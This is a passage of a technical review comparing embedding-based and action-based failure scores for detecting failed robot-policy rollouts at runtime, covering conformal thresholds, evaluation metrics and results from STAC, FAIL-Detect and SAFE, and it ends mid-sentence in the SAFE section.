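# Embedding-based and action-based failure scores for robot policies: what the head-to-head tests of 2024 to 2026 show

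## The two families of failure scores and how a detector is built from them

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images, the robot's own state and sometimes a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually train it to imitate people who demonstrate a task many times. Such policies can fold towels or stack blocks, but they also fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand, such as freezing halfway or carrying on to the placing step with an empty gripper. Runtime failure detection means noticing a failure during the attempt, early enough for a person or a backup program to step in. A detector computes a number, the failure score, that should rise when the attempt is going wrong.

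Most of the scores in this literature are either embedding-based or action-based. Embedding-based scores use the policy's internal activations that represent its current input, while action-based scores use the movements the policy outputs. Since October 2024, a series of studies has computed both kinds on the same recorded attempts, and which kind performs better has kept changing.

### How a policy runs, and what it exposes

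At each planning step, the policy's first layers compress the observation (images and the robot state) into a vector called the embedding. From this the policy computes an action chunk, a short sequence of H future actions. The robot executes only the first H′ of them, takes a new observation and plans again. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop for policies trained by imitation, and nearly all later studies use the same set-up.

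The robot never executes the last H − H′ actions of a chunk, but a detector can use them. With H = 16 and H′ = 8, eight future time steps receive two predictions, one from the old chunk and one from the new. If the two disagree badly, the policy has changed its plan. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built a failure score on this overlap in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. Executing more of each chunk has drawbacks, and so does executing less. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), which is about adjusting that length during execution, lists the drawbacks of replanning often: more computation, interruptions to motion that was going well, and less consistency between successive chunks. A consistency score calibrated at one replanning interval therefore may not work at another, and if the robot executes every chunk to the end, there is no overlap to measure.

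What else a detector can read depends on how the policy generates its actions. A diffusion policy starts from random noise in the shape of a chunk and removes the noise in repeated steps until a usable action sequence remains. A flow-matching policy also starts from noise, a₀, but its network predicts a velocity v at each point along the way, and adding up the velocities carries the noise to an action:

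a = a₀ + ∫₀¹ vₛ(o, aₛ) ds,

where o is the observation and s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished action). With either method, a different starting noise gives a different chunk, so a detector can draw many chunks for one observation and measure their spread. Neither method readily yields the probability of a chunk. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, wanted the entropy of the action distribution and had to estimate it from a batch of samples for this reason.

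Token-by-token policies work like language models. They encode an action as a string of discrete symbols and predict each symbol with a probability distribution over the alternatives, so their output already includes a measure of confidence. OpenVLA is a policy of this type. It is also a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that is built on a vision-language model and follows written instructions across many tasks. It outputs a single action per step, so H = 1 and no predictions overlap, and *SAFE* (2025), the first study to compare many kinds of score on such models, reports no consistency scores for it. π₀ generates chunks by flow matching, so it allows consistency scores but has no token probabilities. π₀-FAST decodes tokens into chunks, so it allows both kinds of score. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot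 Policies*, judge that the field has largely settled on a pretrained backbone with a flow-matching action generator, which leaves fewer new policies with token probabilities.

Drawing extra samples takes time. Xu and colleagues found that a consistency score computed from 256 sampled chunks took 1.45 seconds per step on an A6000 graphics card, while a density model on embeddings took 0.04 seconds or less. They left the consistency score out of their real-robot tests because of the delay. The delay is shorter with fewer samples. In *SAFE*, drawing ten samples instead of one made π₀ 1.52 times slower and π₀-FAST 2.21 times slower, while a small classifier on the embedding added less than a millisecond.

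### From a number to an alarm

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success or timeout. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest description of a detector. The score sₜ is a real number at every time step t and need not be a probability. The detector has a threshold h and raises an alarm at the first step where sₜ ≥ h. If the score stays below h to the end, the detector classifies the rollout as a success.

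Detectors usually combine raw scores over time before applying the threshold, because single steps are noisy and a successful rollout may contain a brief odd moment. Agia and colleagues add up all values since the start, so that slight but constant jitter eventually adds up to a high score. But a running total also grows with time. Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that detectors using full running totals recognise failed rollouts mainly because those rollouts last longer, and so tend to recognise them late. Their own detector, FIPER, sums over a sliding window of recent steps instead. Xu and colleagues use the current step alone.

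Even scores within the same detector can be processed differently. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) smooths its chunk-consistency score heavily, keeping 90 percent of the old value at each step and adding 10 percent of the new one, but does not smooth its embedding distance. A published result for "consistency" or "distance" therefore always depends on the aggregation and threshold as well as the score itself.

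### Conformal thresholds and what they guarantee

Almost all these studies set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs few assumptions about the score. The usual version needs only successful rollouts. Take n of them that played no part in fitting the score, and record for each the highest value the score reached. Sort these n maxima and put the threshold at the k-th smallest, with

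k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the false-alarm rate one is willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. The reasoning is about ranks. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its maximum is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions among them. The chance that it lands above the k-th is then at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

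With 50 rollouts and α = 0.05, k is 49 and the bound on the false-alarm rate is 2/51, or about 4 percent. With ten rollouts, the number Agia and colleagues had for their real robot, k would have to be 11, but there are only ten values. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the ten maxima bounds the false-alarm rate only at 1/11, or about 9 percent. Some detectors omit the "+ 1" and use the plain quantile. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that works on graphs of the objects in a scene, is calibrated this way, so the paper describes its error level as approximate.

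A single constant threshold ignores the fact that a score may normally be low at the start of a task and high during a delicate grasp. Xu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes over time:

1. Split the successful rollouts into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the average score μₜ at each time step.
3. For each rollout in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score rose above μₜ at any moment, after dividing by a scaling function c(t) that lets the margin be wider at some times than at others.
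4. Take the (1 − α) quantile of these largest deviations and call it h. The threshold at time t is μₜ + h·c(t).

Each rollout contributes one number, its worst moment, so the false-alarm bound still covers the whole rollout.

Taking a separate quantile at every time step breaks the guarantee. With α = 0.05 and 20 independent steps, a successful rollout would set off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real scores at neighbouring steps are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. In FIPER's tests, per-step quantiles left 65 percent of successes unflagged, against 84 percent with the time-varying band and 87 percent with a constant threshold. They also caught 91 percent of failures, against 72 and 59 percent respectively. FIPER favours per-step quantiles because they gave the best balance of accuracy and speed.

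The choice between a constant threshold and a band depends on whether time steps are comparable across rollouts. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant because the length of their drawer task varies too much. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a related reason: the robot may work faster or slower in a changed environment, so step 40 of a test rollout no longer corresponds to step 40 of the calibration rollouts.

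Either way, the threshold bounds the chance of an alarm only for successful rollouts that resemble the calibration successes. The bound may not hold in new surroundings, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that hardware wear and sensor drift also invalidate it. When Xu and colleagues began real-robot trials with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, thresholds set on ordinary successes caused most of their detectors to raise too many false alarms, at times flagging nearly every success. The policy still completed some of these trials, but its motion was slow and jerky, and the failure scores were higher. Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often detectors still met a false-alarm target on tasks absent from calibration. The existing detectors they compared met it in 0 to 21 percent of runs, while their own detector, which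 they calibrated differently, met it in 40 to 86 percent.

The calibration guarantee does not cover missed failures. If a score were just a random number for each rollout, a detector calibrated at α = 0.05 would still flag only about 5 percent of successes, but it would also catch only about 5 percent of failures. Agia and colleagues and the FIPER study both state this limit. Limiting missed failures requires calibrating on failed rollouts, which take time to collect and can damage equipment. Podolinsky and colleagues collected and annotated failed rollouts, then searched for thresholds that keep the false alarm rate below one limit and the rate of timely detections above another, both with high probability. No such threshold exists if the score separates failures from successes poorly.

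### The two families

Embedding-based scores differ mainly in how they use past rollouts. A distance score measures how far the current embedding lies from stored embeddings of successful behaviour. A density score uses a probability model fitted to successful embeddings and rises when the model assigns the current embedding a low probability. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network on familiar data to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The copying error grows on inputs unlike that data, so it serves as a measure of novelty. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled successful and failed rollouts. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a probe only on successful demonstrations to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the estimated progress falls too far behind the elapsed time.

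Action-based scores use the spread of sampled actions, the disagreement between successive action chunks, or the token probabilities. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the size of the commanded movements and trains a probe on these signals, so action-based scores, like embedding-based ones, can need failure data.

| Family | Score | Input | Failed rollouts needed | Extra policy samples | Access to internals |
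|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Distance | Embedding | No | No | Yes |
| Embedding | Density or novelty model | Embedding | No | No | Yes |
| Embedding | Trained failure probe | Embedding | Yes | No | Yes |
| Embedding | Progress probe | Embedding | No | No | Yes |
| Action | Variance or entropy | Several chunks for one observation | No | Yes | No |
| Action | Consistency of chunk distributions | Overlap between batches of chunks | No | Yes | No |
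| Action | Consistency of single chunks | Overlap between two chunks | No | No | No |
| Action | Token uncertainty | Token probabilities | No | No | Output probabilities only |
| Action | Trained action probe | Chunk consistency and size | Yes | No | No |
| Mixed | Novelty network on both | Embedding and chunk | No | No | Yes |
| Mixed | Diffusion loss | Chunk and the policy's denoising error | No | Extra network passes | Yes |

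The last two rows do not fit either family. Xu and colleagues feed their RND network both the observation and the planned actions, so its score can rise because the scene is odd, the actions are odd, or the two do not match. The diffusion loss adds noise to an action chunk that the policy has just generated and measures how badly the policy's own network removes that noise. It evaluates an action, but it has to run the policy's network again on the current observation to do so.

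The boundary is also blurred because "embedding" can mean a description of the scene or something close to a plan. An embedding from the image encoder describes the scene before any action exists. Activations in the last layer of a flow-matching policy, just before the output, depend on the half-finished action as well as on the observation. That action starts as random noise, so Seligmann and colleagues had to hold the starting noise fixed to keep the randomness out of their distance score.

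Detectors are also grouped in other ways. Bhardwaj and colleagues sort them into input-level, feature-level and output-level, which separates novelty in the raw images from novelty in the policy's activations. Huang and colleagues distinguish white-box detectors, which need hidden states, from black-box ones, which do not. This distinction is the one that matters to someone using a closed commercial model. The same method name can fall under different labels in different papers. The density score logpZO, from Xu and colleagues, models observation embeddings in its original form and VLA embeddings in *SAFE*. Huang and colleagues use the name logpZO for a method that models action sequences and counts as black-box. Anyone comparing logpZO results across papers therefore has to check which inputs each version used.

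Distance, density and novelty scores are based on the premise that failures look unfamiliar. Because the policy learned from successful demonstrations, a failing policy should end up in states its training data did not cover. But a policy that generalises can also succeed in unfamiliar states. For example, a robot given a box of a new size may close the lid without difficulty, while the embedding is far from anything in the calibration set and triggers the alarm. Agia and colleagues observed this. A trained probe relies instead on new failures resembling old ones, and is vulnerable when they do not.

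Action-based scores mostly assume that a failing policy produces unstable plans. But a policy can also fail smoothly, for instance by placing an object in the wrong spot without hesitation. Successive chunks are then consistent, samples cluster tightly, and the score stays low. Seligmann and colleagues name two more cases, stopping confidently and ignoring the instruction, and note that their embedding distance can miss these as well. Samples can also vary widely when nothing is wrong, as when a robot may pick up any of three blocks first, which is why Römer, Kobras and colleagues reject plain variance as a measure of uncertainty.

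### The basic metrics

By convention, a failure counts as the positive case. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm at any point. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts in which it raises none. Balanced accuracy is their mean, (TPR + TNR)/2, which gives failures and successes equal weight even when one is much more common. For example, if a policy succeeds nine times in ten, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 90 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as expected from guessing at random.

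These three depend on the threshold, but ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *SentryVLA* (2026), a study of uncertainty signals in VLAs, reports the same probability as Vargha–Delaney A₁₂. ROC-AUC needs one score per rollout, but a rollout has a score at every step, so *SAFE* takes the maximum over the whole rollout. A good ROC-AUC means that a usable threshold exists for the test rollouts, but not that calibration would have found it.

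Detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed rollout, usually given as a fraction of the episode. Papers treat missed failures in two ways. *SAFE* counts a missed failure as 1 and averages over all failures, whereas *FIPER* averages only over the failures it caught. A detector that catches half of all failures, each a fifth of the way in, therefore has a detection time of 0.6 in *SAFE* and 0.2 in *FIPER*. Detection time means little on its own, because a detector that flags every rollout at the first step has a perfect detection time and a TNR of zero. Some later studies combine accuracy and timing in one figure.

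An alarm early in a rollout also isn't necessarily an early warning, because a failed rollout often runs until the timeout, long after the robot has dropped the object. An alarm halfway through may come before the mistake or well after it. To tell which, someone has to watch the recordings and mark when each failure began, as Podolinsky and colleagues did for theirs.

For VLAs, tasks are also divided into seen tasks, whose rollouts helped fit the detector, and unseen tasks, whose rollouts did not. The policy itself may have trained on both. For example, *SAFE* runs tests on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks, and holds out three tasks at random from the detector, although the policies had already been finetuned on LIBERO.

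## October 2024 to March 2025: action consistency, then learned densities, on single-task policies

The first two head-to-head tests favored different kinds of score. In October 2024, a group at Stanford and NVIDIA reported that an action-based score outperformed distances between embeddings. In March 2025, a group led from the Toyota Research Institute reported that learned models of the embedding outperformed the same action-based score. Both groups tested small policies that had learned a single task from demonstrations, and built their detectors without failed rollouts.

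### STAC, a distance between successive plans

Agia and colleagues presented their monitoring system, Sentinel, at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2024. It runs a vision-language model that checks video for stalled tasks alongside STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), an action-based score for erratic behaviour. STAC compares successive action chunks where they overlap. A policy that plans 16 actions ahead in effect predicts what the scene will look like after the first few. The new plan should continue the old one if that prediction holds, but probably won't if the object has slipped.

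Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk is unreliable, because a generative policy may sample a path to the left of an obstacle at one step and a path to the right at the next, when both are fine. Agia and colleagues therefore compare distributions. At time t the policy samples a batch of B chunks, and STAC keeps the last H − H′ actions of each, the part the robot will not execute. After H′ steps the policy samples B new chunks, and STAC keeps the first H − H′ actions of each, which cover the same time steps. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two batches is

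D = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2 E[κ(x, y)], with κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β),

where x and x′ come from the old batch, y and y′ from the new one, and β sets how far apart two action sequences must be to count as different. The similarity κ is 1 for identical sequences and falls towards 0 as they separate. The first two terms measure how tightly each batch clusters, and the third measures how much the batches resemble each other.

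In the obstacle example, the two routes are so far apart that κ between them is practically 0. If both batches split evenly between left and right, D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, even though individual chunks often disagree. If the old batch goes entirely left and the new one entirely right, D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If the old batch splits evenly and the new one goes entirely left, D = 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the score also rises when the policy merely settles on one of two good routes.

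STAC sums D over all replanning steps so far in the rollout. The threshold is a high quantile of the final totals of successful calibration rollouts. Since D is never negative, the total never decreases, so a rollout's final total is also its maximum. The conformal bound on false alarms therefore applies to the whole rollout.

This threshold is near the highest total scores that complete, successful rollouts accumulate, so early alarms are hard to trigger. For a failing rollout to trigger one in half the time an ordinary success takes, the differences between its chunks have to accumulate at roughly twice the usual rate.

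The replanning interval also affects STAC's detection rate, even when STAC is recalibrated for each interval. On a block-pushing task, it caught 95 percent of failures when the robot executed eight actions per chunk, 78 percent with four and 61 percent with two. Agia and colleagues attribute this to how little the scene changes within two steps, which makes successive distributions look alike even when the policy is failing.

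### Where STAC beat embedding distance

Sentinel's tests cover three simulated tasks and a real one, each with its own diffusion policy. In PushT, a single end-effector pushes a flat T-shaped block onto a target, which it can do in many ways. In Close Box, two mobile manipulators fold down the three lids of a box within 24 seconds. In Cover Object, the same two robots pull a cloth over an object. In Push Chair, the real task, a mobile arm pushes a chair under a table, using a policy that learned from 15 videos of people doing it. For the out-of-distribution trials, Agia and colleagues changed the size and proportions of the block and the box, or placed the object or chair outside the range of the demonstrations.

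All the scores in this comparison went through the same running total and the same constant threshold, which the authors set at the 95th percentile of 50 successful rollouts (ten for the chair). The embedding-based baseline is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the current embedding z lies from the mean μ of the calibration embeddings and discounts directions in which those embeddings vary a lot anyway:

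d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

with Σ their covariance. The authors computed it on three embeddings: the one from the policy's own encoder, and two from general-purpose image networks, CLIP and ResNet. Output variance is the spread of the sampled chunks. "Nearest-sample consistency" takes the chunk the robot was executing and finds the closest of the B new samples, without comparing distributions. The diffusion baselines are the diffusion loss and a reconstruction score, which also adds noise to a chunk but measures how well the policy's network restores the whole chunk. The temporal variants use the new actions but the previous observation.

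The fullest results are for Close Box, where the policy succeeded in 91 percent of trials with ordinary boxes and 41 percent with resized ones:

| Score | Failures flagged, all boxes | Successes left unflagged, ordinary boxes | Successes left unflagged, resized boxes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC (MMD) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Nearest-sample consistency | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
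| Output variance | 0.26 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Distance, policy encoder | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Distance, CLIP | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Distance, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion loss | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Temporal diffusion loss | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 0.37 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Temporal reconstruction | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

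The distances worked well on ordinary boxes, but with resized boxes all three flagged every success. The distance on the policy's own encoder was the fastest, raising its first alarm in failed rollouts after 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.7 for STAC. An alarm that early can hardly reflect anything the robot did, so it must have been a reaction to the box. Agia and colleagues had the policies read point clouds instead of images so that changes in size and position would stand out in the input. This probably made the encoder distance especially sensitive, but the distances on the two image networks raised the same false alarms.

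STAC scored 0.96 here, only slightly ahead of the diffusion baselines at 0.95 and 0.94. Its lead was clearer on PushT, where only STAC exceeded 90 percent balanced accuracy. Output variance did poorly on PushT because successful rollouts also had widely spread samples. Embedding distance did well, which Agia and colleagues attribute to the fact that unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure in that task.

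The importance of such coincidences depends on how often the policy succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. In Cover Object it succeeded in only 3 percent of the trials with a displaced object, usually failing by releasing the cloth too early in a smooth, consistent motion. STAC detected 12 percent of the failures and output variance detected none. A detector that flagged every displaced object would have been right nearly every time, but Agia and colleagues report no embedding distances for this task. They also report none for a second set of Close Box trials, in which the policy failed with every resized box and STAC detected 65 percent of failures overall. The case against embedding distance therefore comes from Close Box trials in which the policy often succeeded with unfamiliar boxes.

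The chair trials have no embedding baseline either. In ten failed and ten successful rollouts, STAC caught eight failures and output variance caught six, each with one false alarm. A difference of two failures is too small to rank the scores.

One detail of the calibration may have favoured STAC. Agia and colleagues reviewed the successful simulated rollouts by hand and removed those in which the robot succeeded in an unacceptable way, for instance with jitter. This is sensible if jitter counts as misbehaviour, but it also removes the highest action-consistency totals from the calibration set. That lowers STAC's threshold and makes it more sensitive, and it has less effect on a score that ignores actions.

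### Learned models of the observation

Xu and colleagues published the final version of their study at Robotics: Science and Systems in June 2025. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, first computes a score and then applies a time-varying conformal threshold. They tried nine scores, most of which take the observation O as input. O joins the image features from the policy's encoder with the robot's state over the last two observation steps. It has 274 numbers for the simplest simulated tasks and 6,732 for the largest real task.

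Their own proposal, logpZO, trains a flow-matching network that runs in the opposite direction to a policy's, from observations to noise. As Xu and colleagues set it out in their appendix:

1. Take an observation O from the demonstrations and draw Gaussian noise Z. Train a network f to predict the direction from one to the other at every point between them, so that f(O + s(Z − O), s) ≈ Z − O for s from 0 to 1.
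2. At runtime, take the new observation and make a single step from it: Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).
3. Use the squared length ‖Ẑ‖² as the failure score.

The length of Z can serve as a score because the log-density of standard Gaussian noise is a constant minus ½‖Z‖². If the network maps familiar observations to ordinary noise and unfamiliar ones to noise far from the origin, the length measures how improbable an observation is. A related score, logpO, uses the same network to compute the density of the observation O itself. This requires integrating a quantity called the divergence, which is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions, along the whole path from O to noise.

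Because the recipe takes only one step, though, logpZO is closer to a novelty measure than to a density. At s = 0, the network receives the observation without any of the noise paired with it. If observations and noise are paired at random, as is usual in flow matching, the best prediction is the average direction from O to the noise, which is centred at zero. So f(O, 0) should be close to −O, and Ẑ close to zero, for every familiar observation. The length of Ẑ grows on unfamiliar observations because the network was not trained on them. Following the flow all the way, as the main text of the paper describes, would give a proper noise sample and a likelihood.

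That makes it similar to random network distillation (RND), the runner-up. RND's score is ‖g(A, O) − f(A, O)‖², where g is the fixed random network, f is its trained copy and A is the planned action chunk. Both scores measure how badly a network reproduces a known function away from its training data, but RND also takes the actions as input.

PCA-kmeans compresses the training embeddings by principal component analysis, groups them into 64 clusters and measures the current embedding's distance from the nearest cluster centre. Xu and colleagues took it from earlier work on robot fleets and added their own time-varying threshold. SPARC and STAC use only actions. SPARC takes the frequency spectrum of the planned movement and measures the length of the spectrum's curve, which is greater for jerky movements than for smooth ones. The other three scores are learned. Two come from models designed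 to separate uncertainty from lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, and the third measures how curved the flow from observation to noise is.

### How FAIL-Detect's scores ranked

Xu and colleagues simulated four tasks from the Robomimic benchmark: putting a square nut on a peg (Square), passing a hammer between two arms (Transport), moving a can into a bin (Can) and assembling a frame with a hanging tool (Toolhang). They ran each task in its ordinary form and with a simulated bump that raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through. The main results are for flow-matching policies, with 1,000 ordinary and 2,000 bumped test rollouts for most tasks. There are 16 cases, from two accuracy measures on each of eight test sets.

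| Score | Input | Learned | In the top three (of 16) | Best (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation | Yes | 11 | 9 or 10 |
| RND | Observation and actions | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| STAC | Actions | No | 9 | 4 |
| PCA-kmeans | Observation | No | 3 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues give logpZO nine outright wins in the caption of their results figure and ten in the text. Both counts are consistent with the other scores' wins, and the ranking is the same either way. With nine scores competing, each would place in the top three in five or six cases by chance, so PCA-kmeans did worse than chance and STAC clearly better. Barring ties, the remaining scores, including logpO, have at most one win between them. If modelling the density were what mattered, logpO should have done better.

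The best score in each simulated test set had a balanced accuracy of about 76 percent, averaged across the sets. This figure is optimistic because the best score for each set was picked after seeing the results. logpZO and RND led again on diffusion policies, which Xu and colleagues tested on 125 or 250 rollouts per set because these policies run more slowly.

The gap between logpZO and STAC was wider on timing. logpZO was among the three fastest scores in seven of the eight test sets. In all eight, STAC's average alarm came after the average successful rollout had ended, too late to be of much use.

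In the hardware tests, a two-armed robot had two tasks. One was to fold a red towel twice and push it to a corner of the table, and the other was to set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. A person pulled at the towel during some rollouts, and others began with the towel crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, or with a green towel in place of the usual white one for the spill. Each test set had 20 or 50 rollouts. Over 12 cases, logpZO was in the top three nine times and best seven times, RND was in the top three eight times but never best, and PCA-kmeans was in the top three seven times and best once. PCA-kmeans, the plain distance score, therefore did nearly as well as RND on the real robot, although it was the weakest of the four methods in simulation.

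The calibration samples were also small. When Xu and colleagues calibrated on successful rollouts from the changed setting, they set the width of the threshold band with 13 rollouts for the crumpled towel and 10 for the green one, too few to guarantee their target of 5 percent false alarms.

### Whether learning made the difference

Xu and colleagues conclude that learned scores beat those computed directly. But STAC ran with its original constant threshold, while the other scores had the time-varying band. In an appendix they gave STAC the band too. Its alarms came earlier in all eight test sets, and its weighted accuracy, one of the two accuracy measures, rose in five. The same appendix has a sweep of RND over different false-alarm rates, which allows a rough comparison at about the same target of 5 percent:

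| Test set | STAC, constant threshold | STAC, time-varying | RND, time-varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Square, camera bump | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Transport | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Transport, camera bump | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Toolhang | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Toolhang, camera bump | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Can | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Can, camera bump | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

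With the same kind of threshold, STAC beats RND on both Square sets and nearly ties it on both Toolhang sets, but remains far behind on Transport and Can. The threshold therefore explains some of the gap, but on these numbers not most of it.

The threshold explains most of the lateness. With the new threshold, STAC's average alarm on ordinary Square rollouts came at step 119 instead of step 352, and an average success takes 151 steps. The average alarm came before the end of an average success in six of the eight sets. The exceptions were the two Can sets.

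Weighted accuracy is an odd measure to use for this comparison. Xu and colleagues define it as β·TPR + (1 − β)·TNR, where β is the share of rollouts that succeed. The more often the policy succeeds, the more weight the measure gives to catching the rare failures and the less to avoiding false alarms. On ordinary Can rollouts, where the policy succeeds 98 percent of the time, a detector that always raised an alarm would score 0.98, higher than RND's 0.90. Xu and colleagues find logpZO's advantage mainly on this measure and credit RND with a better balance between failures and successes. But only eight of the 16 cases use weighted accuracy, so at least one of logpZO's nine or ten wins must have been on balanced accuracy.

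The definition also implies that the new threshold let STAC catch many more failures on Square. With a success rate of 90 percent, a weighted accuracy of 0.38 means that the original STAC caught between 31 and 42 percent of failures, and 0.76 means that the modified one caught between 73 and 84 percent. The 0.05 for Can with a camera bump is harder to explain. The policy succeeded in 84 percent of those rollouts, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.16 and one that always did would score 0.84. A score of 0.05 requires missing nearly all failures while flagging most successes. Either the time-varying band interacts badly with STAC on this task or the number is wrong, and the Can rows probably shouldn't be relied on much.

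The tests also can't separate the benefit of learning a score from the benefit of using observations, because no density or novelty model was trained on action chunks alone. All six learned scores use the observation, two of them together with the actions, and both scores that use only actions are unlearned. Where a method allowed several inputs, Xu and colleagues chose partly by what worked best, which suggests that adding the actions helped RND. In simulation, STAC beat PCA-kmeans, the only unlearned score that uses observations, by nine top-three places to three. STAC therefore outperformed a plain embedding distance in both studies, and Xu and colleagues added a better way of using the embedding.

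The disturbances also differed in kind. A resized box looks unfamiliar from the first frame, though a policy may still handle it. A camera bump changes the images abruptly but leaves the task the same. Xu and colleagues found that thresholds set from ordinary rollouts still worked after the bump, even though one might expect it to swamp any score computed from observations. They also noticed that the learned scores at times relied more on simple information about the robot's state, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the visual features. This would make the scores less sensitive to a moved camera, and it would fit their recordings, in which logpZO jumped when the nut slipped out of the gripper.

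Xu and colleagues left STAC out of the hardware tests, so SPARC is the only score there computed from actions alone. They excluded STAC because it was too slow with 256 samples per step, the batch size from PushT, and they argue that fewer samples would make its statistics unreliable. Agia and colleagues had used 32 samples for both of their two-armed simulated tasks, including the Close Box trials in which STAC reached 96 percent accuracy, and they computed their scores offline from recorded rollouts. Using 32 samples or scoring offline would have allowed some comparison on the towel and spill tasks, though offline scoring would not have shown that STAC can keep up with a moving robot.

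## June 2025: trained probes, distances and token entropy on vision-language-action models

Qiao Gu, Yuanliang Ju and colleagues, including Haruki Nishimura and Masha Itkina from the FAIL-Detect team, released *SAFE* in June 2025 and revised it that October for the NeurIPS conference. *SAFE* extended the comparison from small single-task policies to VLAs and tested whether a detector fitted on some tasks also works on others. Small probes trained on the VLA's hidden states performed best on average on unseen tasks, although simple action-based scores did best on two of the four simulated benchmarks. Token probabilities, which require no extra computation, were close to useless for detecting failures on OpenVLA.

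The comparison was uneven, though, because every embedding-based score learned from failed rollouts and no action-based score did. Later studies closed much of the performance gap by training networks on token probabilities.

### Policies, tasks and splits

Gu and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST on LIBERO-10, with 50 rollouts for each of the ten tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 54 percent of rollouts, π₀-FAST in 60 percent and π₀ in 85 percent. In each of three random splits, they held out three tasks as unseen. They used 60 percent of the rollouts from the other seven tasks for training and 40 percent for evaluation on seen tasks.

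Their fourth simulated benchmark was SimplerEnv, which imitates scenes from two real-robot datasets. In it, a reproduction of π₀ controlled two types of robot, with four tasks each and 100 rollouts per task. They held out one task per robot, fitted separate detectors for each robot and averaged the results. In the real tests, a Franka arm running π₀-FAST attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures per task and held out three tasks in each of five splits.

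Because LIBERO stops successful rollouts early, Gu and colleagues cut all rollouts of a task to the same length before computing ROC-AUC. They chose each score's settings, such as whether to use the current value or a running total, by its ROC-AUC on the seen-task evaluation rollouts. This makes the results on seen tasks somewhat optimistic, but not those on unseen tasks.

### The scores computed from actions

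OpenVLA encodes each action as seven tokens, one for each dimension of the movement. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th chosen token, Hᵢ the entropy of the distribution it came from, and m the number of tokens, the four token scores are

- maximum negative log-probability: maxᵢ (−log pᵢ)
- average negative log-probability: −(1/m) Σᵢ log pᵢ
- maximum entropy: maxᵢ Hᵢ
- average entropy: (1/m) Σᵢ Hᵢ

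The log-probability depends only on the token the policy chose, while the entropy also depends on how the policy spreads the remaining probability over the other tokens. The choice between the maximum and the average matters when a single dimension is uncertain. If six tokens have probability 0.9 and one has 0.2, the maximum negative log-probability is 1.61 and the average is 0.32.

For the sampling scores, the policy draws ten actions or action chunks for the same observation. Total variance is the sum of the variances of all their components (the trace of the covariance matrix). Gu and colleagues also computed it separately for translation, rotation and the gripper. To compute cluster entropy, they grouped the samples by distance and took the entropy of the group sizes. It is 0 if all the samples fall into one group, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 2.30 if each is on its own.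 The idea comes from work on language models, where differently worded answers may mean the same thing. For a robot, two tight clusters may be two good routes, and cluster entropy doesn't measure how far apart they are.

STAC ran with ten samples here. STAC-Single compares only one old chunk with one new chunk where they overlap, so it needs little enough computation to run on a real robot but is sensitive to chance switches between two good plans.

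### Distances and probes that learn from failures

The distance scores differ from those in the earlier studies, which used successful behaviour only. Gu and colleagues stored embeddings from both successful and failed training rollouts, E_succ and E_fail, and computed

sₜ = d(eₜ, E_succ) − d(eₜ, E_fail),

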